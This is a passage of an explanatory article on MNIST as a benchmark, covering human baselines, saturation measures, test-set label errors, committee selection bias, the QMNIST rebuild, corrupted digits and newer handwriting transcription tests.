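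The test also put people at a disadvantage. More than 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed-limit signs, especially in small images where the digits were hard to read. On images more than 45 pixels across, that person made no errors, while the programs did worse on the closest, most blurred views. A driver would normally see the sign grow larger while approaching it. The result is still stronger evidence than MNIST because it compares a program with measured human answers. It also came several months before Cireşan's group published its 0.23% error rate on MNIST.

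### Speed and starting dates

Roser cautions against reading too much into the chart's steep recent lines, which make progress seem to have accelerated, with MNIST as the slow early case. How fast a line rises depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. He points out that they could have started testing language understanding much earlier, which would have made its line less steep.

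The same applies to the scale of each line. The MNIST line starts at 99.3% accuracy, after years of work on digits at Bell Laboratories, so it shows only the last half percentage point. The gap between the best ImageNet result of 2010 and the trained annotator was 23 percentage points. Normalisation makes both distances look the same. A long, flat stretch on the MNIST line may therefore reflect how hard the last few ambiguous digits were rather than how slowly machines learned to read digits.

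Kiela's argument does have support from a comparison of two similar language benchmarks, which is fairer than comparing either with MNIST. Researchers designed SuperGLUE as a harder, longer-lasting replacement for GLUE, but according to Contextual AI, systems saturated it even faster. The next, much harder group of benchmarks had slightly flatter curves, so the trend was not uniform even within language.

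### What "handwriting recognition" covers

Another objection concerns the name of the line. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), an essay whose title repeats a *Nature* headline she disputes, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. The name reflects what the benchmark's makers hope it measures. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, made the kind of statement she criticises when he wrote that AI could recognise images and speech better than humans.

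Mitchell gives four reasons why a benchmark score can mislead:

- The system may have seen the test questions during training.
- It may have trained on very similar items and rely on their patterns.
- It may use a shortcut. One program for detecting skin cancer relied on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours.
- A good score may not predict performance in the real world as it would for a person.

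She was writing about modern AI systems in general, and not all of her reasons apply to MNIST. The record networks of 2012 and 2013 learned from a known set of training images, so it is not a serious concern that they might have already seen the test questions. Her last reason is more relevant, because MNIST contains single digits that someone has already cut out, scaled and centred, while reading handwriting usually also requires finding the characters in a line of writing and telling letters apart.

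Cireşan and colleagues also trained a 35-network committee of the same design on other characters from NIST. Its error was 0.77% on digits but 21% on letters when capitals and small letters counted as separate classes, and 7.4% on letters when case was ignored. Another of their systems had an error of 6.5% on a set of 3,755 Chinese characters.

These higher errors do not prove that people were better, because the paper gives no human error rate for letters and nobody can reliably tell a capital O from a small o without seeing the characters around it. But a program that misread 7% of letters in 2012 isn't evidence for a general claim about handwriting, however well it read digits. "Isolated digit recognition" would be a more accurate name for the line.

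## What does an MNIST score still tell us?

An MNIST score still separates a weak program from a strong one, but it is little help in deciding which of the strongest programs is best. Above about 99.8% accuracy, the ranking depends on a handful of images, some of them mislabeled, and on how researchers chose the program they reported.

### Is MNIST saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best systems. The top scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better method may spread the scores out again. This definition needs no human baseline, which is useful for MNIST because its human error rate is so uncertain.

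The study covers 60 text benchmarks and finds nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more often affected. MNIST is not among them, but the calculation needs only the scores of the top five systems and the size of the test set:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best accuracies, and *R* measures the gap between them relative to the expected statistical noise. Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of test images, so that very large test sets don't dominate their comparison. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation.

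Five of the lowest error rates reported for MNIST are 0.09%, 0.16%, 0.17%, 0.18% and 0.21%, a range of 0.12 percentage points. With *m* = 100, *R* is 0.0012 / 0.0055 = 0.22 and the index is 0.95, so MNIST is heavily saturated.

The square root makes a large difference here. With *m* = 10,000, the actual number of test images, the gap of 12 images is 2.2 times the noise and the index drops below 0.01, into the lowest category. But this depends on the 0.09% result, which came from a committee chosen using the test set. The same researchers' randomly assembled committees averaged 0.19%. With that figure, the gap between first and fifth is five images, or 0.8 times the noise, and the top systems are again indistinguishable.

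Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling. For MNIST there is better evidence, because other researchers have checked the labels.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for label errors. Their procedure for MNIST was:

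1. Train a small convolutional network and have it estimate the probability of each digit for every test image, always using a version of the network that had not learned from that image.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong.
3. Flag that many images, starting with those where the network most strongly preferred another digit to the recorded one.
4. Show each flagged image to five paid online workers and ask whether they see the recorded digit, the network's digit, both or neither.

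A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. The network flagged 100 test images, and the workers upheld the label on 85 of them. Of the other 15, a majority chose the network's digit on ten and neither digit on three. The last two had no majority. The error rate of 0.15% was the lowest of the ten datasets, whose rates averaged at least 3.3%.

The count of 15 is uncertain in both directions. Nobody checked the other 9,900 images, so the search would have missed any wrong label that the network reproduced. Northcutt and colleagues also acknowledge that a correction can be wrong even when all five workers agree. *Confident Learning* (2019), which describes the search method in detail, reports "blatant label errors" in the training set too, although most researchers had assumed that MNIST had none.

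If the ten agreed corrections are right, a perfect reader would have an error of at least 0.10%. The other five images have no agreed answer, so the practical limit is between 0.10% and 0.15%. A program with an error below 0.10% must match at least one of the ten labels believed to be wrong.

| Test error | Wrong answers | Minimum matches among the 15 doubtful labels | Minimum matches among the 10 with an agreed correction |
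|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.09% | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The 0.17% committee could have made as few as two real mistakes. The 0.09% committee must have improved its score by giving at least one answer that most of the workers would call wrong. The doubtful labels could also account for three quarters of the 20 errors in the usual human estimate of 0.2%.

### How the 0.09% committee was chosen

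The 0.17% result comes from *MNIST Ensemble Classifier*, a GitHub project by the programmer Matuzas77. It combines the answers of 20 networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. Individually, the networks have errors of 0.19% to 0.31%. The current version of the code has an error of about 0.16%.

An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, reached 0.09% with nine networks. They trained 30 networks with each of three filter sizes, 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, on randomly shifted and rotated digits. The test set then influenced the choice of committee three times:

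- Each network trained for 150 passes, and the group kept the version with the best test score.
- They combined networks of the same filter size in threes and picked the ten trios with the best test scores for each size.
- They joined one trio of each size into a committee, tried many combinations, and reported the best.

Their own figures show how much each choice lowered the error.

| What was measured | Test error |
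|---|---|
| One 5-by-5 network, average over passes 50 to 150 | 0.32% |
| One 5-by-5 network, version with the best test score | 0.24% |
| Nine networks in random trios, average | 0.19% |
| Nine networks in the best-scoring trios, average | 0.14% |
| Nine networks in the best-scoring trios, best committee | 0.09% |

Committees of nine networks have an error of about 0.19% when their trios are chosen at random, and even that figure benefits from the first choice. The ten-image difference between that and the reported 0.09% comes from selecting the best performers on the same test set that supplies the final score. The group's 0.13% result is similarly biased, because it is the best of 1,000 random three-network committees that averaged 0.20%. An and colleagues describe all this openly, but 0.09% is too low as an estimate of the error on new digits. A fair procedure would choose the committee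 using images held back from the training set and use the test set only once.

### The rebuilt test set

Researchers can also overfit the test set collectively. Hundreds of papers have reported results on the same 10,000 images, and a method that happens to suit those images is more likely to be published and copied. Researchers could measure this effect using the 50,000 test images that the Bell Laboratories group never distributed.

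Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the lost MNIST test images by writing a program to repeat the original image processing. They repeatedly compared its output with the known training images and corrected the program until the two sets nearly matched. They then checked it on the known test images. A version of LeNet-5 had an error of 0.82% on those originals and 0.81% on their reconstructions, so the rebuilt images were a good substitute. The whole reconstruction is called QMNIST.

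They then tested programs trained on MNIST on the 50,000 unused images.

| Method | Original 10,000 images | Unused 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

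Every method did worse on the unused images, but the ranking stayed the same except that VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two modern convolutional networks, swapped places. The difference between those two was within the margin of error on both sets. Decades of reusing the same test images had made error rates look slightly too good without misleading researchers about which methods were better.

Yadav and Bottou explain this by the fact that all programs take the same test. If one program is wrong on *a* images that a second gets right, and the second is wrong on *b* images that the first gets right, then the first is worse with 95% confidence when

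a − b ≥ 1.7 √(a + b)

Suppose the first program makes 200 errors and the second 170, with 40 errors made only by the first (*a*) and 10 only by the second (*b*). The difference of 30 is well above the significance threshold of 12, and it would remain significant even after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons. The absolute error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments on the same test set, the 95% interval for the first program's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%.

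Any comparison with the 0.2% human estimate relies on the absolute error rate. The committee of three had an error of 0.24% on the original images, close to that estimate, but 0.32% ± 0.05% on the unused ones. People might also do worse on the unused images, but nobody has tested this. Reuse may not explain the whole increase either, because the census half of the original test set comes from few writers, so the two sets may differ a little in difficulty.

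Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than an overused test set.

### Corrupted digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019) measured the effect of such a change in *MNIST-C*. They made 15 altered versions of the test set, with changes such as noise, blur, fog, rotation and stray lines, and kept the digits readable. They then tested a simple convolutional network trained only on normal MNIST images.

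| Change to the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.22% |
| Random specks (shot noise) | 98.26% |
| Rotation | 93.73% |
| Zigzag lines drawn across the digit | 91.79% |
| Only the outlines of the strokes kept | 67.17% |
| Digit shifted within the frame | 56.33% |

Accuracy averaged 91.21% over the clean set and 15 altered sets, and the error rate was about 11 times as high as on clean digits alone. Mu and Gilmer looked at the misread images and judged that most were easy for a person to read, but they did not measure human accuracy.

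The shifted digits are the most striking case, because moving a digit hardly affects a human reader. MNIST's digits are all centred, so a network can score over 99% without learning to handle other positions. This is easy to fix once the problem is known, and the same network reached 99.07% after further training on shifted digits. The record committees were trained on shifted or distorted copies, so they would probably have handled shifted digits better without further training.

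Training on some corruptions helped much less with others. Mu and Gilmer collected 31 kinds of corruption, trained the network on 30 and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the omitted kind rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

### Small deliberate changes

An attacker can find tiny pixel changes that alter a network's answer while the digit looks the same to a person. A common defence against these adversarial examples is to include them in training. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks trained this way on their corrupted digits. The networks averaged between 79% and 81% accuracy, well below the ordinary network's 91%.

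On brightened images the ordinary network scored 97%, while the three defended networks scored 45%, 31% and 10%, the last no better than guessing. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found that a network with one of these defences treated every pixel as either black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to one or the other, so this removes small changes with almost no loss. Brightening the whole image can presumably push the dark background past the cut-off and ruin the digit.

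The same type of training had improved resistance to corruption on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. So a defence that works on MNIST may rely on the simplicity of its images, and researchers need to test it on other datasets before drawing general conclusions.

### Full pages and historical documents

MNIST also leaves out most of what reading handwriting involves. In current tests, multimodal models, which accept both images and text, transcribe whole paragraphs or pages. The usual measure is the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcription, divided by the length of the correct text.

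The results vary widely with the material. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, an essay by a historian, reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. The character error rate was 1.67%, or 0.69% without counting punctuation, capitals and ambiguous text. The essay compares this with error rates for professional typists, but those come from older studies of people copying typewritten pages, so, as with MNIST, there is no human result on the same test.

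*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) presents a broader test of 453 images of print and handwriting in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest character error on the handwritten documents, at 28.5%. Its error was 4.0% on ten paragraphs of modern English handwriting, where several other systems came within two points of it, and 56.3% on German administrative records from 1470 to 1805. Part of the error on full pages comes from reading the text in the wrong order, which can't happen with single digits. On medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, *ATHAAR* (2026) reports a character error of 16.3% to 21.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best system it tested.

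Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same images in *WildHandBench*. Its 500 difficult documents, mostly in Chinese and English, include letters, medical records and homework. The table compares people's scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 18 models. For every score, 100 is perfect.

| Material | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 69.9 | 75.7 |
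| Tables | 74.8 | 60.4 |
| Formulas | 86.6 | 79.4 |
| Average | 77.1 | 71.9 |

The model was better on free text and people were better on the rest. The people had one attempt and no outside help, and they often typed question marks for characters they couldn't read. The free-text score counts a question mark as a wrong character, much as the 1992 NIST test did for its human reader. The model usually guessed. On one medical record it wrote two plausible diagnoses that were not on the page, while the human reader typed question marks for most of the words. Such a guess may score better than question marks, but it is worse for a doctor or patient who relies on the transcription.

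All these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so current error rates may be lower.

### Successors and present uses

Two replacements from 2017 keep MNIST's image format, so researchers can run their existing programs with little or no change. EMNIST adds handwritten letters to the digits. Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 pictures of clothing and other fashion products in ten categories and is harder to classify than MNIST. For more realistic images, researchers turned to datasets of photographs, such as CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in these too, in about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test images and 6% of ImageNet's.

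MNIST is still commonly used to teach and to check new code. Simple methods reach 97% or 98% accuracy, as An and colleagues note, so a student whose network gets only 85% knows something is probably wrong with the program. The experiments are also quick. Matuzas77's 20 networks take 30 to 45 minutes to train on a graphics card, whereas a single network in the 2012 committee took almost 14 hours.

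Speed is also why researchers try out new ideas on MNIST before moving to larger datasets. *RECAP* (2026), for example, tests a learning method loosely based on how connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The networks learn only from clean MNIST digits and then classify 75 altered test sets, which cover 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Repeating this on large photographs would take far more computing.

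MNIST suits this experiment on corrupted images because established networks already classify its clean digits almost perfectly. If a network does well on the clean images and fails on the altered ones, the corruption is the likely cause. The effect would be harder to isolate on a task where the network already misclassified a third of the clean images.
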